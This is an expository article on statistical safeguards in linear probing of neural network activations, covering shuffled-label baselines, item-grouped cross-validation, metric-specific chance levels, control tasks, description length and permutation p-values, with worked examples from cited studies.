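# Shuffled-label baselines and item-grouped cross-validation in linear probing experiments

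## What a linear probe measures and what chance means

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to test whether a linear rule can recover some property of the input or output, such as a word's part of speech, the truth of a statement or the correctness of an answer. A high score on held-out examples suggests that the activations carry the property in an accessible form, but a flexible probe or a careless split of the data can produce the same score. Researchers use two standard safeguards against this. A shuffled-label baseline is the score of the same procedure after the labels are randomly reassigned, which shows what score to expect when the labels are unrelated to the activations. Item-grouped cross-validation keeps all rows derived from one question, fact or patient on the same side of every train-test split.

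Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces probing to two groups who trained classifiers on static word vectors in 2015. The word "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks and compared the classifiers to thermometers at many different locations.

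### How a probing experiment runs

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a vector of numbers called its activation. The researcher runs a set of inputs through the model without changing its weights, and records the activation at one layer and one token position for each input. This gives a table with one row per input, one column per dimension of the activation, and a column of labels for the property of interest. The probe is an ordinary classifier trained on this table, with no further use of the language model.

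*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) applies this routine to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small 36-layer language model, to find where it distinguishes short-term from long-term choices. The researchers used 600 prompts, each a question followed by one choice, and recorded 2,560 numbers per prompt at each layer. They trained one probe per layer on 80% of the prompts and tested it on the rest, keeping both prompts of a matched pair on the same side of the split. Test accuracy rose from about 80% at layer 0 to 99.2% at layer 26, or one mistake on 120 test prompts. Accuracy also depended on the token position. The researchers first recorded the activation at a trailing newline that is identical in every prompt, and the best probe reached only about 93%. They got 99.2% after moving to the last token of the choice.

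The running example is a larger case, invented but typical. A researcher has 500 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Each question is an item, and each option is a candidate. The model reads each question four times, each time followed by a different candidate, and the researcher records a 4,096-dimensional activation at the candidate's last token. This gives 2,000 rows. The correct candidate for each question is labeled +1 and the other three are labeled −1, so 500 rows are positive and 1,500 are negative. The probe has to tell correct candidates from wrong ones.

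The usual probe is a logistic regression. It has one coefficient per dimension, which together form a vector w, and an intercept b. The score of a row with activation x is w·x + b, and the probe predicts +1 when the score is positive. Training means finding the w and b that minimise

L(w, b) = (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + (λ/2n) ‖w‖²

where the sum runs over the n training rows and yᵢ is the label of row i. The quantity yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) is positive when the probe gets the row right, and larger when it does so by a wider margin. A margin of 3 costs 0.05, a margin of 0 costs 0.69, and a margin of −3 costs 3.05. The last term is the L2 penalty, which makes large coefficients expensive, and λ is the regularisation strength. The Python library scikit-learn minimises this same objective. Most existing code sets the strength through a parameter C = 1/λ, so a small C means a strong penalty;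 the documentation page scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* deprecates C from version 1.10 in favour of a parameter alpha that equals λ. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used C = 0.1, or λ = 10.

Probes are deliberately restricted to a linear rule so that they measure how accessible a property is to a weighted sum. Accessibility can grow from layer to layer even as the amount of information shrinks. A network computes each layer from the one before, so a later layer cannot hold more information about the input than an earlier one. Yet when Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, for the category of the picture, the error on validation images fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they probed. A strong enough classifier could extract the category even where it is hard to access, so its accuracy would not show this difference between layers. Hewitt (2019), in *Designing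 and Interpreting Probes*, points out that a neural network can classify a camera's photographs, but nobody concludes that the camera has learned image classification.

### Why training accuracy carries no information

Linear probes are weaker than neural networks, but in 4,096 dimensions they can still fit a training set perfectly, whatever its labels. The activations of the n training rows form a matrix X with p columns, one per dimension. If n is no larger than p, and no row is a weighted sum of the other rows, then the equations Xw = t have a solution w for any list t of n target numbers. When t is the list of labels, w gives every row a score equal to its own label, so the probe makes no mistakes on the training data.

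That argument holds whatever the labels mean. If the researcher labeled each of the 2,000 candidates by coin toss, a linear classifier could still classify all of them correctly, because it has 4,096 coefficients to satisfy 2,000 equations. A training accuracy of 100% on the real labels is therefore not evidence about the model.

A linear probe can fit many arbitrary labellings perfectly even when there are more data points (rows) than dimensions. In the 1960s Thomas Cover counted the labellings that a flat boundary can produce, out of the 2ᴺ ways to label N points with two classes. For points in general position in p dimensions (no unlucky alignments), the count is twice the sum of the binomial coefficients "N − 1 choose k" for k from 0 to p. In two dimensions, a flat boundary can produce all 8 labellings of three points and 14 of the 16 labellings of four points. In 4,096 dimensions, it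 can produce every labelling of up to 4,097 points and exactly half the labellings of 8,194 points.

Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, restate this as a threshold for large datasets. Random balanced labels become separable, with probability tending to one, once the ratio of dimensions to rows exceeds 1/2. The threshold is lower when the classes are unequal, and for Gaussian data it drops to 0.255 when 90% of the labels belong to one class. The running example has a ratio of about 2.05 with all rows in the training set, and a higher ratio when some rows are held out.

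Separation also explains why the penalty is needed. If some w classifies every training row correctly, then 10w does too, with margins ten times as large and a lower logistic loss. Without a penalty, the coefficients can grow without limit and no finite best fit exists, as Candès and Sur explain. The L2 term keeps them finite. A strong enough penalty also prevents the probe from fitting every row, although a moderate one often leaves training accuracy at or near 100%.

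Real activations are not always in general position. If the researcher had recorded them at the last token of the question, before the model reads any candidate answer, the four rows of an item would be identical and no classifier could separate the correct one. But when each activation comes from a distinct text, a probe usually has ample room to overfit, that is, to fit accidents of the training rows. Alain and Bengio warned in the original paper that probe measurements become meaningless when a probe overfits a surplus of features, and suggested reducing the number of features first.

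### Folds, items and leakage

So the probe has to be scored on rows it was not trained on. A single train-test split does this, but it wastes data and makes the score depend on one random draw. In k-fold cross-validation, which scikit-learn's *Cross-validation* describes step by step, the researcher divides the rows into k parts, or folds, trains the probe on k − 1 of them, and scores it on the remaining one. The researcher repeats this until each fold has been the test set once, then reports the average score. In the running example with k = 5, each probe is trained on 1,600 rows and tested on the other 400.

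A row-level split assigns the 2,000 candidates to those folds at random, so most questions have some candidates in training and others in the test fold. Item-grouped cross-validation instead assigns the 500 questions, 100 to a fold, and keeps all four candidates for each question together. Grouping matters because rows from one item are not independent. The scikit-learn guide gives the example of patients who each supply several samples. A flexible model may learn features of the individual patients, and only a test on new patients will reveal this. The library's GroupKFold splitter keeps each group in a single fold, provided that the researcher supplies the group identifiers.

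Leakage occurs when information about the test rows enters the training or selection of the probe. This can happen through items shared between the training and test sets, or through tuning. For example, a researcher who tries twenty values of C and keeps the one with the best test score has used the test labels to choose the probe, even if no test row was in a training set.

### The value of chance for each metric

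Belinkov imagines a probe with 87.8% accuracy and asks whether that is high or low. If two classes are equally common, it is far above the 50% expected from guessing. If 90% of the rows have the same label, it is below the 90% you would get by always predicting that label without using the activations.

Analytic chance is the calculated score for predictions that are unrelated to the labels. For accuracy, if class k makes up a share πₖ of the labels and the probe predicts class k for a share qₖ of the rows, a prediction matches its label by chance with probability Σₖ qₖπₖ. When K classes are equally common, every πₖ is 1/K, so the sum is 1/K regardless of how often the probe predicts each class. When the classes are unequal, the sum depends on the qₖ and is largest when the probe always predicts the most common class. The proper reference for accuracy is then the majority class's share of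 the labels, which is 75% in the running example.

Balanced accuracy avoids this dependence. It is the fraction of correct predictions within each class, averaged over the classes. A probe without signal is right on a fraction qₖ of class k, and because these fractions add up to 1, their average is always 1/K. For example, a probe that accepts 60% of the correct candidates and rejects 78% of the wrong ones has an accuracy of 73.5%, which is below the majority share. Its balanced accuracy is 69%, against a chance value of 50%, which shows that the probe has found signal despite its low plain accuracy.

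AUROC does not use a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive row scores above a random negative row, with ties counted as half. If the scores are unrelated to the labels, each row is equally likely to score higher, so chance is 0.5 at any class ratio. Each fold has its own probe, and the probes may use different scales, so scores from different folds may not be comparable. It is therefore safer to compute AUROC within each fold and average the results than to pool all 2,000 scores.

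For multiple-choice data, the most natural metric is often top-1 choice within an item, which is the share of questions where the highest-scoring candidate is correct. Chance is 1/n for an item with n candidates, and for a whole dataset it is the average of 1/n over the items, not 1 divided by the average number of candidates. If half the questions had two options and half had four, chance would be 37.5%, whereas dividing 1 by the mean of three options gives 33.3%. If the code resolves ties in favour of the first candidate, a probe with constant scores always answers "A", and its top-1 score is the share of questions whose answer is A.

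The table gives the expected scores in the running example for three rules that never look at an activation.

| Metric | Marks every candidate wrong | Tosses a fair coin per candidate | Marks a random quarter correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Top-1 within the question, ties broken at random | 25% | 25% | 25% |

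The "dummy estimators" that scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring* recommends for baselines automate this sort of comparison.

These values are averages over many hypothetical runs, so the result of a single run will vary around them. For top-1 choice over 500 independent questions, where chance is 25%, the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 500), or 1.9 percentage points, so a useless probe will usually score between 21% and 29%. Cross-validation can widen this spread because probes from different folds share most of their training rows, so their errors may not be independent.

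### From a score to a claim

A score above chance can still be misleading. The probe may be flexible enough to memorise associations that have little to do with the property, such as which word goes with which label. Related rows may appear in both the training and test sets, as when a row-level split divides the candidates for one question. The researcher may also have used the test data to choose the layer or regularisation strength, or to compute the means and standard deviations used to scale the activations. With shuffled labels, a probe should score near chance if the test rows are truly separate from the training rows, so a higher score can reveal some of these faults, but not all.

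A probe can also beat chance on a network that has not been trained. Alain and Bengio probed a small network for handwritten digits while its weights were still random, and the error on test images fell from 8% on the raw pixels to 2% after the random layers. Accuracy above 1/K is therefore not enough to show that training put a property into a network, which requires a comparison with an untrained copy.

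Even a clean score doesn't show whether the model uses the property. The probe is trained after the model, and Belinkov lists this disconnect between the probe and the model's own task among the method's main limitations. He cites experiments by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which probes could recover a property from models whose training task did not require it. To test whether a model uses a property, a researcher has to intervene on the activations and measure the effect on the output. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added the direction found by their layer-26 probe to the activations at one layer at a time, and measured how strongly the model then favoured long-term completions. Their preference score was 0.17 without intervention. At one fixed strength, adding the direction raised the score to 0.72 at layer 19, but only to 0.40 at layer 26, where probing had worked best.

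## Random labels for each word: Hewitt and Liang's control tasks

A probe that predicts a word's part of speech can get many answers right without using anything the model has computed about the sentence. It can identify the word from its activation and predict the tag that word usually had in training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can score by memorising tags in this way. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags, and compared its score with the part-of-speech probe's.

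### Two grammatical tasks and their random versions

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model from 2018. ELMo starts with a context-independent vector for each word, then passes it through two layers that mix in information from the surrounding words. They trained their probes on 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of English with hand-made grammatical annotations, and reported accuracy on a separate development set from the same corpus.

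In part-of-speech tagging, the probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as adverb or plural noun. In dependency edge prediction, it picks the word that a given word grammatically depends on. In "greed can blind love", for example, the object "love" depends on the verb "blind".

A control task keeps the inputs and the set of possible answers but replaces the labels. Linguists call a distinct word a word type and each of its occurrences a token. For the tagging control, Hewitt and Liang drew one random tag per word type and gave it to every token of that type. They drew tags according to their real frequencies, so common tags stayed common. The dependency control needed a different scheme because a four-word sentence has no fifth word to serve as an answer. For each word type, they drew one of three rules: attach the word to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

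ELMo cannot have learned these labels in training, because they are random. The probe has to identify each word from its activation and memorise its label separately, since the label of "cat" is unrelated to the label of "dog". The highest possible control-task accuracy on held-out text is the share of tokens whose word type occurred in the probe's training set, plus chance accuracy on the remaining tokens. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

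### A word seen 20 times

Suppose a corpus has four equally common tags, and the word "love" occurs 20 times, 12 as a noun and 8 as a verb. The researcher puts 16 occurrences in the training set and 4 in the test set, two of them nouns and two verbs. A probe that can identify the word but gets no information from its context does best by tagging every test occurrence as a noun, the most common tag for "love" in training.

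| Labels | Tags of the 16 training occurrences | Correct on the 4 test occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Real tags | 10 noun, 6 verb | 2 |
| Control task, where "love" drew "adverb" | 16 adverb | 4 |
| Shuffle of individual rows | a mixture of all four | 1 on average |

On this word the probe scores 50% on the real task and 100% on the control task, so its selectivity is −50 points. A probe that detected the grammatical role from context but could not tell words apart would score 100% on the real task and about 25% on the control task, for a selectivity of 75 points. Negative selectivity appears in several of the results below.

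The last row of the table is an ordinary shuffled-label baseline, on which the probe's accuracy falls to chance. Hewitt and Liang contrast their design with 2017 experiments in which Zhang and colleagues randomised labels example by example to show that neural networks can fit noise. In a control task, all tokens of a word share a label, in both the training and test sets. A control accuracy of 90% on held-out rows is therefore not a sign of leakage, although the same accuracy after a row-level shuffle would be. If the researcher kept all occurrences of each word on one side of the split, control accuracy would also drop to chance, because no test word would have appeared in training.

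### Accuracy and selectivity by type of probe

Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons, which have one or two hidden layers between the activation and the prediction and so can combine features non-linearly. For dependencies, the probe has to score pairs of words, so a bilinear probe takes the place of the linear one. It multiplies the two words' activations through a single weight matrix. The default multilayer probe had 1,000 hidden units. All results are percentages or percentage points, from ELMo's first contextual layer.

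| Task and probe | Setting | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, linear | default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| | dropout 0.4 | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| | weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Tagging, one hidden layer | default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| | dropout 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependencies, bilinear | default | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
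| | dropout 0.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| | L2 penalty 0.01 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| Dependencies, one hidden layer | default | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| | dropout 0.4 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| | L2 penalty 0.1 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

On tagging, adding a hidden layer to the linear probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points and lowered selectivity by 21.5 points. A second hidden layer changed little (97.3% accuracy on the real task, 93.2% on the control task). But the linear probe also recovered 71.2% of the arbitrary tags on held-out text, so restricting a probe to a linear rule does not prevent it from memorising words.

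Dropout, which sets a random part of the probe's inputs or hidden units to zero at each training step, was the most popular way to regularize a probe at the time. It helped the linear and bilinear probes but barely helped the multilayer ones, and it made the multilayer ones slightly less selective on tagging. Shrinking the hidden layer worked much better. Cutting it from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the tagging probe's accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 12.2 points on the control task, presumably because a narrow layer can encode 45 grammatical categories more easily than thousands of unrelated word labels.

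The L2 penalty helped most on dependencies, where a weight of 0.1 raised the multilayer probe's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 and lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points. Hewitt and Liang tried four strengths from 0.01 to 10 and found no broad range that worked. Training on fewer sentences also made tagging probes more selective, but greatly reduced accuracy on dependencies. A researcher who tunes the penalty only to close the gap between training and test accuracy may therefore get a probe that memorises words.

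### The reversal between ELMo's layers

Several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech better from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang reproduced this with a linear probe, which scored 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. Its selectivity, however, rose from 26.0 on the first layer to 31.4 on the second. The multilayer probe's accuracy also fell, from 97.3% to 97.0%, while its selectivity rose from 4.5 to 8.8.

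Their explanation is that the first layer is closer to the input words, so a probe can more easily identify the word there and use it as a clue to the tag. The second layer might then represent parts of speech just as well, or better. This remains a hypothesis, because high control accuracy shows that a probe could recover word identity from a layer, but not that the probe trained on real tags relied on it. Hewitt wrote in *Designing and Interpreting Probes* that the result "merely reopens the question".

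The reversal is also less general than Hewitt and Liang suggest. They describe the second layer as more selective for every probe on both tasks, but in their table the bilinear dependency probe has a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

A comparison with an untrained network is more persuasive. Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's contextual layers with random ones but kept the trained word vectors underneath. A multilayer probe then tagged 97.1% of words correctly, compared with 97.0% for ELMo's second layer. Accuracy alone therefore gives no sign that the second layer learned anything about parts of speech. Selectivity was 1.6 for the random layers and 8.8 for the trained one, however, so the two accuracy scores may well have different causes.

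Control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. The same linear probe scored 75.7% on the control task with the random layers, 71.2% with ELMo's first layer and 65.2% with its second. In contrast, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports substantially lower control accuracy for a random model than for a trained one. The model can't have learned the random mapping from words to labels, but a probe can identify the word more easily from some activations than from others.

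### Is learning the task different from finding the information?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that a good probe should be bad at memorising. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between the tag T and the activation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but the average log loss of a probe q bounds it from above:

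loss(q) = H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q)

The KL term measures how far the probe's predicted probabilities q are from the true probabilities p, and it is never negative. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, H(T) − loss(q), and the most accurate probabilities give the tightest bound. On this definition, we have no reason to limit a probe's capacity. Pimentel and colleagues call the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy.

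They also object to the control task itself. It removes ambiguity by treating "love" as always a noun or always a verb. A lookup table that is given the words can solve it optimally with no learned parameters. And memorising words is part of knowing a language, so they see no reason to penalise a probe for it. The lookup table objection seems the weakest, because a probe receives vectors and still has to identify the word from them, which is the ability Hewitt and Liang wanted to measure.

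Pimentel and colleagues prefer to keep the real labels and degrade the input. Their control function replaces each contextual activation with a fixed vector for the word type, and the gain is how much less uncertainty remains with the activation than with the fixed vector. They tested multilingual BERT, another language model, in eleven languages. For English tags, 0.39 of 3.61 bits remained uncertain with fixed word vectors from a method called fastText, and 0.23 with BERT, a gain of 0.16 bits. BERT left less uncertainty than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. In Turkish the estimated gain was −0.13 bits, although a true gain cannot be negative, because the fixed vector is a function of the activation. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimate to the difficulty of learning that function from limited data, so their estimates also depend on how easily a probe can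 extract information.

Pimentel and colleagues also prove that if every sentence produces distinct activations, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about the tags as the raw sentence does. This consequence of their theory is more awkward, because mutual information then cannot be used to measure what the model has achieved. They accept this and conclude that researchers should find a rigorous definition of ease of extraction, but do not attempt one.

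### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had proposed a measure of that kind, called description length. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The description length is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels, including the bits needed to convey the probe that predicts them. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, the message is short.

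Their online code measures this without transmitting any weights. The sender transmits the first small block of labels using log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of classes. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block, using −log₂ p(label) bits per label. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue with larger blocks until no labels are left. If a probe needs many examples before it predicts well, the early blocks take more bits. An alternative, the variational code, explicitly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights.

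Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tagging data, using a probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 consists of ELMo's context-free word vectors, and the lengths are for the online code.

| Layer | Accuracy, real / control | Kilobits, real / control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. This happened for the same reason as in the "love" example: without context a probe cannot resolve ambiguous words, and the control task has none. Voita and Titov instead treat the result as a failure of accuracy as a measure. The real tags still needed a much shorter code and a smaller probe. The variational code removes unnecessary units during training, and on layer 1 it cut the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the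 real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random ones.

Description length was also more stable. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task than on the real tags for eight of ten probe sizes, but the real tags had the shorter code for all ten. The first contextual layer had higher accuracy than the second with one random seed and lower accuracy with another, but their code lengths differed clearly. The first layer's code was shorter, at 96 kilobits compared with 115, so on the real task description length ranks the layers as accuracy does, not in the reverse order given by selectivity. The method is still in use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes both codes and notes that the variational one often gives loose bounds, though the two agreed in Voita and Titov's experiments.

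### How selectivity and gain relate

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to reconcile Hewitt and Liang with Pimentel and colleagues. They rearranged the loss equation:

loss(q) = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(T) is the same for every probe and layer, so a low loss can come from activations that carry a lot of information about T, or from a probe that closely fits the true probabilities. Zhu and Rudzicz match these to Hewitt and Liang's two explanations and conclude that the dichotomy is valid after all.

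They then argued that selectivity, measured in log loss instead of accuracy, and the gain of Pimentel and colleagues have nearly the same error as estimates of information, differing only in terms that do not matter for choosing a probe. Their proof assumes that the control labels are independent of the activations. Labels fixed per word type are not, because an activation that reveals the word also determines its control label. No uncertainty about the label then remains, so the control loss is simply KL(p_c ‖ q_c), the probe's failure to fit the control labels, and the difference between the two losses becomes

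control loss − real loss = KL(p_c ‖ q_c) − KL(p ‖ q) − H(T | R)

The KL(p_c ‖ q_c) term is relevant because it depends heavily on how well the probe memorises words, which Hewitt and Liang set out to measure.

The experiments don't show that selectivity and gain are equivalent either. Across more than 10,000 probe configurations, the rank correlation between the two was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because accuracy and log-loss versions of the same criterion correlated about as weakly. A more natural reading is that all of these criteria ranked the probes differently.

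Pimentel and colleagues can therefore claim that a powerful probe is the right tool for estimating how much information is present, and that low selectivity does not invalidate high accuracy. Hewitt and Liang can still claim that a 0.6-point difference between layers is hard to interpret when the same probes can memorise most of the vocabulary. Description length is the more direct measure of how easily a probe can learn a property.

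### Positions in a chain of thought

A control task can group examples by something other than the word, as long as a probe could exploit the group's identity. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) grouped by position in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They had two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, write out their reasoning on 9,120 questions from 25 tasks. They then copied single activations from this chain of thought into a run where the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the answer was correct and "failed" otherwise. They trained a linear probe for each task to predict the label, keeping all activations from a question in the same fold.

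Activations from early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting an activation's position in the chain. Grouping by question does not prevent this, because the same positions occur in nearly every question. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two kinds of control probe, using the penalty already chosen for the real probe.

The origin control follows Hewitt and Liang's design but uses position instead of word type. All activations at a position share one fixed random label, so the probe can succeed only by recovering the position and memorising its label. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, separately in each fold. This preserves each position's true success rate but randomises which questions succeed there.

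Suppose two positions have equally many activations, and 40% recover at the early position and 10% at the late one. A probe that uses only position will rank early above late, which gives an AUROC of 0.70 on the real labels and, on average, the same on the within-position control. If the origin control randomly assigns "recovering" to one position and "failed" to the other, position alone gives an AUROC of 1. The within-position control thus estimates how much position contributes to the actual score, while the origin control tests whether the probe can memorise arbitrary labels for positions.

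The table gives average AUROC over the 25 tasks, at the layers on which Mehrafarin and Konstas focus.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity against within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

Position explains little of the real score, since a probe limited to position reached only 0.552 and 0.532. Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model. Origin selectivity was negative only for Qwen on Causal Judgement (−0.021), a set of questions about what caused an event. The real probe was near chance there, with an AUROC of 0.524 and a standard deviation of 0.053 across folds, so its within-position selectivity of 0.042 is weak evidence of any signal.

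Neither control rules out question difficulty as an explanation for the probe's accuracy. Some questions may have recovering activations throughout the chain and others almost none. A probe that recognised easy questions would then beat chance on new questions, even if it could not tell recovering activations from failed ones within a chain. The within-position shuffle breaks the link between labels and difficulty, along with any other difference between activations at the same position, so the probe's advantage would still count as selectivity.

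## One hundred prompts and 8,192 features: testing a probe against shuffled labels

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks keep one pattern in the random labels, because all occurrences of a word share a label. The ordinary shuffled-label baseline leaves no pattern for a probe to learn. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, used this baseline to test a probe with 8,192 features and only 100 rows of data.

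### Predicting a clarifying question

Jalal-Kamali gave six language models everyday requests that touch on values, such as comforting a friend whose father has just died. Llama 3.3 70B received 100 of these prompts and wrote substantive answers to 58. For the other 42, it asked for clarification, which Jalal-Kamali calls a derail. Five other models judged each response without knowing which model had written it, and the most common verdict became the label.

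The probe had to predict a derail before the model wrote its first word. Jalal-Kamali recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, at every fourth of the model's 80 layers. Each prompt supplies one row, so a random split of the rows cannot divide an item. At each of the 20 layers, the procedure ran as follows:

1. Divide the 100 prompts into five folds of 20, with nearly the same share of derails in each (eight or nine). This is stratified cross-validation.
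2. Set one fold aside, and choose the strength of the L2 penalty by a second cross-validation within the other 80 prompts.
3. Train a logistic regression on those 80 prompts with the chosen penalty, and predict the 20 that were set aside.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each fold, and compute the balanced accuracy.
5. Shuffle the labels and rerun the entire procedure, 200 times.

With 80 training rows in 8,192 dimensions, the probe can fit almost any labelling, so only its accuracy on the held-out prompts counts as evidence. Balanced accuracy on the real labels was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20. From layer 36 to layer 76 it stayed between 0.83 and 0.87, peaking at 0.866. Accuracy was higher with the real labels than with shuffled ones at every layer from 4 onward, and from layer 16 onward it was higher than in all 200 shuffled runs. Jalal-Kamali does not report the mean or spread of the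 shuffled scores, but we can derive what the mean should be.

### Why shuffled labels score at chance

Suppose the researcher shuffles all 100 labels and trains the probe on 80 prompts. The shuffled training labels determine the probe, and the probe determines the 20 test predictions. The remaining 20 labels can still fall on the test prompts in any order, and every order is equally likely. If a share πₖ of these labels belongs to class k, each test prompt has probability πₖ of carrying label k, whatever the probe predicted for it. If the probe predicts class k for a share qₖ of the test prompts, its expected accuracy is therefore

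Σₖ πₖqₖ

This is the same sum as for analytic chance, so it equals 1/K when K classes are equally common, whether the probe always predicts the same class or has memorised all its training labels.

With unequal classes, a shuffled-label probe's accuracy depends on how often it predicts each class. If 70% of the labels belong to one class, a probe that has learned nothing scores 0.70 by always predicting that class, but 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 by predicting both classes at random in proportion to their frequency. A very strong penalty shrinks the coefficients until the intercept determines every prediction, which gives 0.70. With a weaker penalty, chance patterns in the training rows make the probe predict both classes, and accuracy falls.

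Balanced accuracy avoids this dependence, so with shuffled labels it averages 0.5 on Jalal-Kamali's 42/58 split whatever the probe predicts.

### How far shuffled scores stray from chance

Even if the mean score under shuffled labels can be calculated directly, the researcher still needs to run the shuffles to estimate how much the scores vary. A probe score of 0.63 would stand out if shuffled runs rarely exceeded 0.55, but not if one in ten reached 0.65.

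The usual shortcut is the binomial standard error, which is 5 percentage points for 100 predictions when chance is 50% (5.1 for balanced accuracy with a 42/58 split). It assumes the 100 successes and failures are independent, but in cross-validation they are not, because any two of the five training sets share 60 of their 80 prompts, and each prompt is used once for testing and four times for training.

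An extreme case shows how this widens the spread. Suppose the 100 prompts consist of 50 pairs of near-duplicates, with each pair split between two folds, and the probe gives each test prompt the label of its twin. After a shuffle, the twins have the same label about half the time. If they do, the probe gets both right, and otherwise it gets both wrong. The score then depends on only 50 independent outcomes, so its standard deviation is about 7 points instead of 5. Real prompts resemble each other less closely, but any similarity across folds also widens the spread.

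Jalal-Kamali's result at layer 0 suggests that the effect was substantial. By the binomial formula, a balanced accuracy of 0.63 is 2.6 standard errors above chance, and only about one in 200 useless probes would do as well. Yet layer 0 is not among the layers that beat their shuffled scores. If the threshold was the usual 5%, at least ten of the 200 shuffled runs must have reached 0.63. For a bell-shaped distribution centred on 0.5, that requires a standard deviation of about 8 points. This estimate rests on a single rounded score, but a researcher relying on the binomial formula would have reported a signal at layer 0, where the permutation test found none.

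### From shuffled scores to a p-value

A permutation test turns the comparison into a probability. Golland and Fischl applied it in 2003 to classifiers that separate two groups of medical scans, where measurements are also many and examples few. The null hypothesis is that the labels are unrelated to the activations. If that is true, the real labelling is just one more random labelling. With m shuffles there are m + 1 scores in total, and the real score is equally likely to hold any rank among them. If b shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

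p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

From layer 16 onward b was 0, so p = 1/201, or about 0.005. This is the lowest p-value possible with 200 shuffles, and it is the same whether a probe beat the best shuffled run narrowly or by 20 points. Readers can often recognise the minimum in published results. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) reports p = 0.0099 for more than one diagnostic task, which matches 1/101, the minimum for 100 shuffles.

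Many programs compute b/m instead, which can be exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, showed why this is wrong. The fraction b/m is an unbiased estimate of the probability that a shuffled score reaches the real one. But when the null hypothesis is true, b is equally likely to take any value from 0 to m, so a researcher who rejects whenever b/m ≤ α makes a false discovery with probability

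(⌊mα⌋ + 1) / (m + 1)

where ⌊mα⌋ is mα rounded down. With 200 shuffles and α = 0.05, this is 11/201, or 5.5%, which does little harm. With α = 0.001 it is 1/201, five times the intended rate. Phipson and Smyth were mainly worried about genetics, where a study may test 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would get a p-value of zero, and no correction for multiple testing could remove them.

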